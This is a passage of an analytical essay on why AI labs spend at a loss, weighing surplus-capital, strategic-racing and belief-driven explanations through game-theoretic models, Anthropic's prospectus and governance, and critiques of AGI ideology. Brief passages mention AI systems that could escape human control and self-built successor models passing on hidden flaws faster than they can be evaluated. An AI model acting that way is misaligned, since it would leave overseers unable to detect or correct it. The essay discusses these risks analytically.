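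Nobuo Okishio, a Japanese economist sympathetic to Marx, made the point rigorously in 1961. In an economy that produces only corn, farmers might grow 100 bushels by using 50 as seed and feed and paying 30 in wages for 100 hours of work. They make 20 bushels of profit on an outlay of 80, or 25%. A new method grows the same 100 bushels with 60 bushels of seed and feed but only 50 hours of work, which cuts the wage bill to 15 bushels. Profit is now 25 bushels on an outlay of 75, or 33%.

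The ratio of *c* to *v* has risen from 1.7 to 4, and the rate of profit has also risen. Okishio proved that the rate of profit generally rises when firms adopt only methods that cut their costs at current prices and real wages stay the same. It can still fall if wages rise. If the hourly wage in the example doubled, profit would drop to 10 bushels on an outlay of 90, or 11%, but higher wages, not machines alone, would have caused the fall.

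Defenders such as Andrew Kliman reply that Okishio's proof values inputs and outputs at the same prices. But a firm may buy machines at a high price and sell its products after prices have fallen. Defenders also point to evidence that the rate of profit has fallen. Timcke cites Esteban Maito, who found a downward trend across 14 countries since the nineteenth century, and Michael Roberts, who found a decline across the G20 economies since 1950.

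A long decline wouldn't prove Marx's explanation, though. Standard economics also predicts that returns fall as a country builds up capital, because the best projects come first. Starting in 1950 also makes the decline look larger, since much of Europe and Japan was short of capital after the war.

High margins at Nvidia or AWS don't settle the question, because a margin is profit divided by sales, while Marx's rate of profit is profit divided by the capital invested. A company that earns $10 on $50 of sales has a 20% margin, but its rate of profit is 10% if it needed $100 of capital and 5% if it needed $200. Marx's theory is also about the average rate across the economy, so it is compatible with a few very profitable firms.

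The argument about AI may not depend on the falling rate of profit. Non-Marxist economists have also argued that the world has more savings than good investments. Ben Bernanke described a "global saving glut" in 2005, and Larry Summers later revived the idea of "secular stagnation", a lasting shortage of demand and investment. If they are right, there could still be surplus capital that needs an outlet, even if Marx was wrong about the cause.

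### Why AI, and why a race?

The view best explains why the labs can raise so much money. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in a single quarter and has permission to buy back another $227.3 billion of its shares. Companies usually return money when they have more than they can invest well themselves, and the shareholders then have to put it somewhere. But Nvidia's surplus comes from unusually high profits on AI chips, not from a shortage of profitable investments.

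Interest rates are also a problem for this view. A glut of capital should push them down, because lenders compete for borrowers. But Gulf News reports that bond yields reached new highs in the autumn of 2026 and that investors moved from AI shares into bonds. CoreWeave's finance chief ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at those yields. A Marxist could reply that the AI boom has used up the surplus, as an outlet is supposed to do. That may be true, but then the theory can fit both low and high interest rates.

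Surplus capital explains the choice of AI no better than Marx's formula does. The Queen's University essay compares AI with the internet boom and the 2008 housing crisis, and Timcke adds the market for NFTs (digital collectibles). These examples suggest that surplus capital makes some boom likely without determining which one. The choice of AI seems to depend on what investors expect from the technology.

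Surplus capital also doesn't explain why labs race. An investor who only wanted an outlet could settle for one huge, slow project. The pressure to release a model before rivals do comes from competition, and Marx's account of firms copying each other's machines describes that pressure well. But the same pressure would exist if capital were scarce. Surplus capital lets the labs race for longer and spend more than their own sales would allow.

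Timcke thinks the boom could end in gradual takeovers, a sudden market fall or regulated AI utilities, and he expects each of these to destroy a large amount of capital. He would be wrong if the labs and their suppliers earned good returns for a decade without large write-downs. But he gives no date, so his prediction could take a long time to test.

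## The view that firms spend to secure a strategic position

Competition pushes labs to train and release models before their rivals do, even when capital is scarce. A firm may be right to spend money it won't recover, because holding back could lose it even more. Suppose a lab expects to lose $10 billion on its next model. If it skips the model, its customers will move to a rival and it will lose future business worth $30 billion. Building the model puts a $10 billion loss in the lab's accounts but leaves it $20 billion better off than skipping it would.

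A strategic position is an advantage that rivals would find hard to undo, such as customers who can't easily switch, a reserved supply of chips, or a research lead that keeps growing. Fear of being shut out by a rival's position can explain why several labs lose money at once, and why their combined losses may never pay off.

### A contest in which everyone pays

In a simple model, two labs compete for a market worth $100 billion to whichever spends more on research. Each chooses its budget without seeing the other's, and the loser doesn't get its money back. Economists call this an all-pay contest. Unlike bidders in the dollar auction, who can keep raising their bids, each lab chooses only once.

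Neither lab can settle on a predictable budget. If one were sure to spend $40 billion, the other would spend $41 billion and make a net gain of $59 billion. The first would then prefer to spend $42 billion, and so on up to about $100 billion, where winning no longer brings a profit. At that point the lab that expects to lose would rather spend nothing. But its rival could then win with $1 billion, and the bidding would start again.

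The contest has an equilibrium in which each lab picks its budget at random, with every amount between $0 and $100 billion equally likely. A lab that spends $30 billion then wins 30% of the time, so its expected winnings are $30 billion and its expected gain is zero. The expected gain is also zero for any other amount in the range, so neither lab can do better by changing its plan alone.

Each lab spends $50 billion on average, so their combined spending averages $100 billion, the value of the prize. Half the time they spend more than that. On average, the winner spends about $67 billion and comes out $33 billion ahead, while the loser loses the $33 billion it spent.

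The randomness represents that neither lab can predict the other's budget. Real labs don't choose their budgets at random. If both could commit to spending $1 billion and let chance decide the winner, each would expect to gain $49 billion.

If the labs are in a contest like this, both should show losses until one wins, and the loser should never recover its money. Their combined losses could exceed everything the winner ever earns, even though both labs understood the odds and wanted only profit. Adding labs doesn't reduce average total spending. With three, it is still $100 billion, and two of them lose whatever they spent.

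But a profit motive can explain a lab's losses in this contest only up to what the prize is worth to the lab, since no lab should plan to spend more than that. This limit is hard to apply because nobody knows how large the prize is.

The contest probably exaggerates the waste, too, because coming second in AI isn't worthless. OpenAI and Anthropic both have revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year. Suppose the winner gets $100 billion and the runner-up $40 billion. Each lab is sure of at least $40 billion, so they compete only for the other $60 billion. Each spends $30 billion on average and expects to have $40 billion left after that spending. The amount a race wastes therefore depends on how much more the winner gets than the runner-up.

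### Incumbents defending a business

A profitable company can have more to lose than a start-up. Suppose an incumbent has a business worth $100 billion, and AI will create a new market worth another $100 billion. If the incumbent wins the new market, it has both. If the start-up wins, it gets the new market and its product destroys the incumbent's old business. So the incumbent is competing over $200 billion and the start-up over $100 billion.

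In equilibrium, the start-up stays out half the time, and the incumbent wins three-quarters of the time. The incumbent spends $50 billion on average and ends up with an expected $100 billion after costs, the same as its business was worth before AI. But if the incumbent promised to stay out, the start-up could take the market for almost nothing.

Executives at profitable companies have defended their AI spending in similar terms. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was a greater risk.

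If Meta's existing business is worth $1.5 trillion, Zuckerberg would have to believe that $200 billion of otherwise wasted spending lowers the chance of losing that business by at least about 13 percentage points for it to break even. That number isn't absurd, but nobody can check it, and a chief executive who wants to build something enormous has an obvious reason to believe it.

Pichai's argument also depends on how much of an overinvestment Google could recover, and he pointed out that it could use extra infrastructure elsewhere in its business. If Google overinvested by $50 billion but could put 60% of that to other uses, it would lose $20 billion. An independent lab with no other large business has less use for spare chips, though it may be able to rent some out.

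The defensive motive fits Google and Meta better than OpenAI or Anthropic. Advertising funds Google's and Meta's AI spending, and AI could plausibly take that revenue away. OpenAI and Anthropic had no business to protect when they began. By late 2026 they had large revenues and long contracts to defend, but this can't explain why they entered the race.

### When it pays to release first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release AI that might be unsafe. In its model, each of two firms can release its technology in the first of two periods, or spend that period testing it and decide in the second. A safe technology earns a profit, while an unsafe one causes a catastrophe, after which the firm withdraws it and bears only part of the social cost. The two technologies may share the same flaws, because labs build their models in similar ways. A firm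 that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows.

In an example that uses their formulas, a safe model earns $100 billion a year from the whole market, and an unsafe one costs $100 billion in liability. There is a 55% chance that both labs' models are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. A year of testing would show for certain whether they are safe. A lab that releases a year early keeps 80% of the market afterwards, and labs that release together split the market and any liability. The table shows one lab's expected profit over two years, in billions of dollars.

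| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Lab releases now | 17.5 | 26 |
| Lab waits | 9 | 22.5 |

The 26 in the top row is a 45% chance of earning $100 billion and then $80 billion, minus a 55% chance of paying $100 billion. Whatever the rival does, the lab makes more by releasing now. But if both release, each expects $17.5 billion, less than the $22.5 billion each could have had if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom.

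The example also produces losses like those in the puzzle. When both labs release now, each expects to lose $5 billion in the first year. They accept this loss, which they would have avoided by testing, to keep their market share in the second year.

The result depends on how much of the market the early lab keeps. If it keeps only 60%, both labs wait. If it keeps 65%, both waiting and both releasing are stable outcomes, because each lab does better by doing what it expects its rival to do. The labs can then race solely because each fears the other will, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by "fear of missing out".

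Competition can also make firms release products too slowly. If testing reveals little and two rivals' technologies have similar flaws, each firm can learn whether its own product is safe by watching the other's release. Both may then hold back, even though their combined profit would be higher if they released.

Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large first-mover advantage. Users generate data that improves the model, better models help a lab build their successors, and customers who have built a model into their work find it costly to switch. But they acknowledge research suggesting that the data advantage may be weak in some markets. The labs' recent history also suggests that the first-mover advantage is modest. OpenAI had the first mass-market chatbot, but Anthropic has since overtaken it in revenue, though part of that lead comes from how the two companies count sales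 through partners.

The model is about when to release a product whose safety is uncertain. It leaves out training costs, which account for much of the labs' losses, so it can explain why labs would accept early losses for market share but not why their losses are so large.

### Racing when everyone expects to lose

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety work delays AGI but lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that affects everybody. They assume that being first is enormously valuable.

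They find that splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms raises total speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. They also find that firms expect to gain from AGI only when there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, AGI has negative expected value for each firm, but the firms race anyway.

In a simplified example of how this can happen, AGI is worth $100 billion to the lab that builds it first, and each lab is equally likely to do so. There is a 20% chance that AGI instead causes a catastrophe that costs every firm $100 billion, including those that stayed out of the race.

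With two labs, each expects 80% of $50 billion minus 20% of $100 billion, a gain of $20 billion. With four, the expected gain is zero. With five, each expects to lose $4 billion. But a lab that drops out while the other four continue still faces the catastrophe and has no chance at the prize, so it expects to lose $20 billion. It would pay up to $16 billion to stay in a race that it wishes nobody were running. (In the actual model, more firms also make doom more likely.)

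Dziuda explains the reasoning in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. Since the firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The summary suggests that this could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions of dollars in it. A rule that slows every lab would protect each from being overtaken.

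This argument only partly explains the labs' financial losses. A lab that drops out can't escape a catastrophe, but it can stop losing money. The argument therefore applies to financial losses only if the firm would incur them anyway. That is true of Google if a rival's AI would ruin its search business, and of Anthropic for the compute contracts it can't cancel, but it wasn't true of a new lab that had signed no contracts.

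Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom also depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can lower the risk, because firms spend some of the money on safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources raise it. So if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, the abundant capital that pays for the labs' losses is most dangerous when many firms are racing.

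### How much of the speed comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to work out how much of the labs' speed comes from competing for a commercial prize. In the model, three labs choose how much of their compute to devote to research, and a lab that finishes sooner has a better chance at the prize. Sales before the race ends don't count towards the labs' payoff, so these labs would race even if they earned nothing along the way.

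In the main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. The probability of catastrophe is 75% if they race and about 4% under the rule. Without a contest for the prize, over 90% of that gap would disappear.

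But labs also race because each bears only part of the danger it creates. The share of the gap due to the contest depends on which of the two reasons Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%.

These percentages don't measure what motivates real labs. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then adjusts the strength of the contest until the model produces that share. This shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs that take the danger seriously to move this fast. A lab that thought the danger was small would move this fast in a weaker contest.

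Gan's most useful result for the position view is that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead. This is an extreme case, since real open models appear with a delay and labs keep much of their research private, but it shows that the race depends on labs being able to keep an advantage. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, because labs still gain as much from speed.

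### Falling behind for good

The case for spending at a loss is strongest if a small lead can become permanent. RAND, a policy research organisation, calls this a "decisive economic advantage" in a report on competition between blocs of countries. It says the advantage arises when better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another until those behind can't catch up.

Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another. If both work at the same pace, the second lab will stay three months behind, which it can survive. But if the leader's better models let it do research twice as fast, it will do two years' work in the next year while its rival does one, and the gap will grow to fifteen months.

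Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" for the point at which AI agents can build and train new models themselves, so that Claude could continuously improve itself. Anthropic hasn't reached that point, but it reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. More code may not speed up research proportionally, though, and a rival with good coding models of its own would speed up too.

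thezvi reads Anthropic's IPO filing as making closing the loop its core business plan, and as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A draft of the prospectus also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, because new releases drive usage and revenue.

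A prospectus is weak evidence of a company's motives, though, because companies list anything that might hurt them, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Warnings about falling behind are therefore routine, but warnings that a company's plan for keeping up may be dangerous are less common. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that, according to the filing, models that build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and new models might come too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to pay for this race even though it admits its safety work may not keep up.

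These claims suggest that Anthropic is spending at least partly to avoid being left behind. But a company that only wanted money to expand would tell investors the same things.

### Owning part of a rival

A cloud or chip company can buy a strategic position by investing in an outside AI lab. These deals bring the investor sales, as with Microsoft and OpenAI, but a stake also works as insurance. Google's Gemini competes with Anthropic's Claude. If customers switch from Gemini to Claude, Google loses sales, but its Anthropic shares should become more valuable.

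The compute contracts that go with these investments also secure a customer for years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon covers the ten years to April 2036. That averages about $11 billion a year. If Anthropic becomes the leading lab, Amazon will have a large part of Anthropic's business without having built a leading model itself.

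Owning part of a rival should make a company race slightly less hard. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion when Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion, so Google owns at least a fifteenth of the company. In the contest for $100 billion, Google would get about $7 billion even if Anthropic won, so winning would be worth only $93 billion more to Google than losing. The two companies' average combined spending would fall from $100 billion to about $90 billion. These stakes therefore weaken the race only a little, and the money that comes with them lets the independent labs spend more.

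### National lead

Governments have their own reasons to want a lead in AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the AGI race and shows how two rivals could race no matter how bad a catastrophe would be.

Suppose leading is worth *W* to a country, following is worth *F*, and a catastrophe that costs every country *D* has probability *p*. A country that deploys first expects *W* − *pD*, and one that lets its rival deploy first expects *F* − *pD*. The difference is *W* − *F*, so the risk of catastrophe does not affect the decision, even if *D* is enormous.

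This works only if the rival will deploy anyway and is equally likely to cause a catastrophe. If one country's restraint would make the other slow down or give both more time for safety work, then *D* matters again. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes a rival more likely to race, and that people overestimate what the winner would gain.

Officials may not do this calculation carefully. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

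National rivalry better explains why governments don't stop the race than why labs run at a loss. OpenAI and Anthropic raise their money mainly from investors, and a US lead over China does not in itself earn those investors a return. The rivalry can help them indirectly if governments that want a national lead regulate the labs lightly or buy their products.

### A means to profit, or power for its own sake?

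A firm might want a dominant position because dominance brings profit, or because the people who run it want the power. If the firm only wants profit, this view partly overlaps with the view that losses are investments. It adds an explanation of why each lab spends more than it would if its rivals held back, and why the labs as a group can lose money even if some make large profits.

One way to separate the two motives is to ask what the firm would accept for its position. Suppose a lab expects its lead to bring $200 billion in profit, and a rival offers it $250 billion to leave the industry. Owners who want profit should take the money. If they refuse, they either expect more than $250 billion in profit or want something besides profit.

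Some companies have had to choose between helping their own AI lab and earning money from a competitor's. SpaceX has leased compute to Anthropic, a direct rival of its own model, Grok. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. A company that cared above all about leading in AI would have strong reason to keep those chips, unless it couldn't use them. Google also sells compute to Anthropic, so both companies seem willing to give up some strategic position for money.

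Some leaders could also pursue power at their shareholders' expense. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Anthropic's founders together control a narrow majority at their company. But having that control doesn't show how they would use it. A founder convinced that AI will transform the world might also refuse a generous offer, for reasons that have little to do with profit or power.

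The position view predicts that a lab spending mainly for fear of being overtaken would cut back if it knew its rivals had done so, whereas a lab that wants to build AGI as soon as possible would carry on. Anthropic's stated stance fits the first description. According to thezvi's reading of its filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow its development unless the whole industry does. However, a promise to slow down if everyone else does commits a lab to little when nobody expects the others to slow down.

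### People can race without being in a race

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, doubts that AI developers are right to think they are in a race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she distinguishes between people building AI very fast and speed being their best selfish move. Similarly, chess champions could play fiercely at an event where all the prizes were for checkers, but that wouldn't make it a chess tournament.

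Her main image is of several cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing another city pull one in isn't a good enough reason to want the biggest horse.

The argument matters because people use the race to justify taking risks with other people's lives and giving up on coordination. Both justifications require that the incentives actually form a race, not just that people behave as if they do.

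Grace's argument has less force as an objection to the position view. A mistaken belief about incentives can make a lab spend just as much as a correct one, so the view could explain the losses even if Grace is right. The outlook for investors would be worse, though, since a lab could win the race and gain nothing of value for the money it spent.

Her argument is also stronger for superintelligence than for ordinary products. A lab that is first to release a better coding tool gains customers and can see the revenue. Nobody has comparable evidence that a lab would benefit from being first to build a system that might escape human control.

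Choi and colleagues' model allows a case between a real race and a simple mistake. In the example where the early lab keeps 65% of the market, each lab is right to release if it expects the other to, and right to wait if it expects the other to wait. Each would prefer that both wait, so reliable evidence that the rival was waiting would be enough to stop them. At 80%, each lab would earn more by releasing even if it knew its rival was waiting, so the labs would need a rule with penalties to make them wait. How closely either example matches the real AI industry depends largely on how long an early lead lasts, and the labs' history so far suggests that commercial leads don't last long.

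## The view that belief in transformative AI drives the spending

A commercial lead of a few months is a poor reason to lose billions of dollars. But someone who thinks AGI is a few years away and matters more than any business may not mind the loss. For that person, a lab's losses are like a charity's spending, which no one expects to be earned back.

In a 2024 talk at Stanford University, Sam Altman said "I don't care, I genuinely don't" about whether OpenAI burns $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could find a way to pay its bills, according to American Affairs. OpenAI's revenue that year was $3.7 billion, so $50 billion must have sounded like an exaggeration, but the company is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026.

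A chief executive might also tolerate losses because the money belongs to other people. But Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, although he later acknowledged a small indirect stake through an investment fund. Gains on OpenAI's shares were therefore an unlikely motive for him at the time. He could still benefit in other ways, since some of his investments did business with OpenAI and running the company made him famous and influential.

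### Three different beliefs

People who explain the race by belief often run together three claims:

- AGI will do enormous good, so building it matters more than making money.
- AGI will be dangerous unless careful people build it first.
- AGI will come whatever any one lab does.

Amodei has written in detail about the enormous good AI could do, including eventually ending poverty and doubling the human life span to 150 years. Someone who believed only this would want AGI soon but wouldn't mind who built it. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The promise hasn't slowed the race. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing hard in late 2026, perhaps because each doubts that the other qualifies or thinks AGI isn't close enough.

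The belief that careful people must build powerful AI first explains why a lab would race against other labs. According to The Week's *Anthropic: The 'responsible' AI company?*, the writer Jasmine Sun says Amodei believes that powerful AI might destroy humanity, and that survival depends on Anthropic building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do.

People who held this belief founded several labs. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, made public in their later legal fight, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI, partly to concentrate on safety, and started Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Each founder added another competitor because they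 thought the existing labs couldn't be trusted.

Whether this made the world safer depends on how much the newcomers sped everyone up. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless lab builds AGI first and 10% if a careful one does. A careful lab enters the race with a one-in-four chance of winning. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 17.5%. But if the extra competition makes every lab hurry and so adds more than 2.5 percentage points, the careful lab's entry has raised the risk. Its founders also have to be right about which lab is careful, and founders are poor judges of that.

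The claim that AGI will come anyway removes a reason for holding back, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to spend money. Musk said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised that it was happening with or without him, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. He still needed a motive for taking part, which could have been safety, money or curiosity.

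### OpenAI as a charity

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research lab. Its founders said they wanted to advance AI for humanity's benefit without needing to generate a financial return. They and their backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations.

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Any profit above the caps would go to the non-profit, which kept control of the whole organisation. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, even if OpenAI went on to capture much of the world economy.

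OpenAI also publicly warned investors that they could lose their money and that it had no obligation to make a profit. It said they would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

The warning fits the belief view very well, but OpenAI also capped investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, which would be unnecessary if they were donating. An investor who took the warning literally would also have had little reason to invest for profit, because there would be no return if OpenAI failed and the return might be worthless if it succeeded. People who invested for profit must have expected OpenAI to become very rich while money still had value.

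The amounts OpenAI raised under each arrangement are more informative than the arrangement's wording. OpenAI raised about $130 million from donors. When it offered investors a capped return, it raised $1 billion from Microsoft alone in 2019, and Microsoft's total reached roughly $13 billion by 2023. Donors' conviction was enough to start the lab, but they gave only about a hundredth of what Microsoft then supplied.

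### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence looks like the clearest case of a lab funded on belief in transformative AI. Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They said its only product would be a safe superintelligence and it would do nothing else until then, so that commercial pressure couldn't distort its work. It raised $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of about $5 billion. In April 2025, still without a product, it raised about $2 billion more at a valuation of about $32 billion.

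When an interviewer asked Sutskever in November 2025 how his company would make money, he replied that it was concentrating on research and that the answer would reveal itself. OpenAI had told its investors much the same thing in 2019.

Sutskever's conduct is better evidence of his motives than his words. In 2025 he turned down Meta's attempt to buy his company. Such an offer can help distinguish an owner who wants profit from one who wants something else, but his refusal is not conclusive, because he may have expected his shares to be worth more later. His co-founder Gross left for Meta soon afterwards.

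It is less clear that the company's investors believe in transformative AI. They included the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, which have to earn a return for their backers. Shares from the first round rose roughly sixfold in value in about seven months, after allowing for dilution, although the company had no users. A founder who cares only about superintelligence can therefore still offer investors a good capital gain.

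### Anthropic's purpose and its founders' control

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has never been a non-profit. The directors of such a company must weigh its stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. In 2021, Anthropic's stated purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison 2026). The current wording refers to humanity's long-term benefit.

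The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's 318-page prospectus. But the prospectus doesn't rank the mission above profit. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic describes balancing shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and the public benefit. The directors are allowed to give up profit for the mission, but no one has specified how much.

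*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes a draft of the filing that Reuters saw. The draft warned of decisions that may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". The mention of long-term interests matters because a company that was only postponing its profits would have to warn shareholders only about the short and medium term. The wording may just reflect legal caution, though, since lawyers tend to draft warnings broadly and a broad warning does the company little harm.

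The draft also gave an example of a sacrifice, saying that Anthropic had chosen not to build image and video generators, even though they would sell, so that it could use its compute for research and safety. The choice could equally be good business, since Anthropic was so short of compute in the third quarter of 2026 that it paid heavily for extra capacity.

Anthropic's founders control the company through a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Founder LLC holds the share, and each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast its votes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that this 50.1% doesn't depend on the founders' economic stake and that new shares can't dilute it. The founders' wealth is in ordinary Class A shares.

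The founders can give away most of their wealth and still have a majority of the votes. Together they hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, or a little over 9% of the company at the offering. Each has pledged 80% of their stock to charity. If they all gave it at once, they would own less than 2% of the company.

A founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC, which weakens an earlier test of motives. If Anthropic's founders keep their shares after the lock-up ends, they may expect large profits, or they may just want to keep their votes.

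Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' stock at about $99 billion before the offering. At the offering price, the stock was worth about $141 billion, so the pledges came to about $113 billion and would leave each founder with around $4 billion. The filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable.

A founder who pledges to give away four-fifths of every gain benefits less personally from a higher share price. But a founder who sincerely wants to give away $16 billion would presumably rather give away $32 billion. The pledge is therefore good evidence against greed but weak evidence that the founder isn't racing for a higher valuation.

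Critics doubt that good intentions will survive a stock market listing. Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times compares Anthropic's purpose with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". Seven years after Google listed, the Federal Trade Commission charged it with deceiving users about privacy. Google settled without admitting wrongdoing. A Reuters Breakingviews column describes the moral commitment of Anthropic's founders as apparently sincere, but warns that competition with American and Chinese rivals could lead the company to do too little to control its technology.

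Google's example is less useful as a guide to Anthropic than it looks, because Anthropic's outside shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust that elects most of the board. thezvi thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, but outside shareholders couldn't. If Anthropic races after its listing, its leaders can't easily blame shareholders. They could blame the company's $895 billion in commitments to suppliers, which create pressure to grow regardless of who has the votes.

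Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, which includes her interview, also quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on why the legal form matters. Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Musk's high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed more than the price. The law therefore lets Anthropic turn down a fortune but doesn't make it likely to do so.

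### Ideology and empire

Some critics accept that belief drives the labs and think the beliefs are the problem. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements. Their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* lists transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements hope to enhance or surpass humanity with technology, expect superintelligence to transform civilisation, or give great weight to the long-term future.

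Gebru and Torres argue that the goal of building AGI came from these movements, not from any ordinary engineering need. They trace the movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted transhumanism and was president of the British Eugenics Society. They also describe how wealthy sympathisers have funded the labs. They object that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and would prefer tools with a defined purpose, which engineers can check.

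Ideas about superintelligence have influenced AI labs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a central figure in the rationalist movement, has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Yet Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the race. People in these movements have founded AI labs, funded them, worked on making them safer and campaigned to shut them down. A shared ideology can't by itself explain why some of them try to build AGI, because it also produced several of the loudest opponents of building it. The eugenics history may be a good reason to distrust some of the ideas, but it can't by itself explain why people try to build AGI either, because an engineer can want AGI without being influenced by Huxley.

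The journalist Karen Hao pays more attention to what the beliefs do inside a company. Her *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 250 people, about 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. She compares the labs to colonial empires, which took land and labour while claiming to civilise the people they took them from. In her account, the labs take data, water, energy and cheap labour, such as that of Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing text for OpenAI. They justify this by promising to benefit humanity and warning that a worse empire could otherwise develop the technology first.

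Hao describes staff with an almost religious attachment to AGI, divided between those who hoped to speed it up and those who feared it. But she argues that the mission is also a way to gather power. It attracts talented people to a grand project, justifies collecting capital and brushing aside objections, and is vague enough for the leaders to reinterpret when their plans change. The mission can serve these purposes whether or not the leaders believe in it.

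The failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 illustrates her point. The non-profit's board fired him, as it was legally entitled to do. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of whom were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and all but one of the directors who had fired him left the board. The staff may have thought he was best for the mission, but they also had a lot of money at stake, and nobody can tell from the letter they signed which mattered more.

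Boards that try to protect a company's mission may harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. Fortune (2026) reports that the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk" in a paper, after the ice cream company. OpenAI's board arguably achieved the opposite of what it intended, since the people most willing to restrain the company lost their seats.

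### Why people who fear AI build it

Hao's account leaves unclear why people who think AGI could kill everyone would still build it, since greed is a poor explanation for risking one's own life. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a cynical answer and then argue that it is incomplete.

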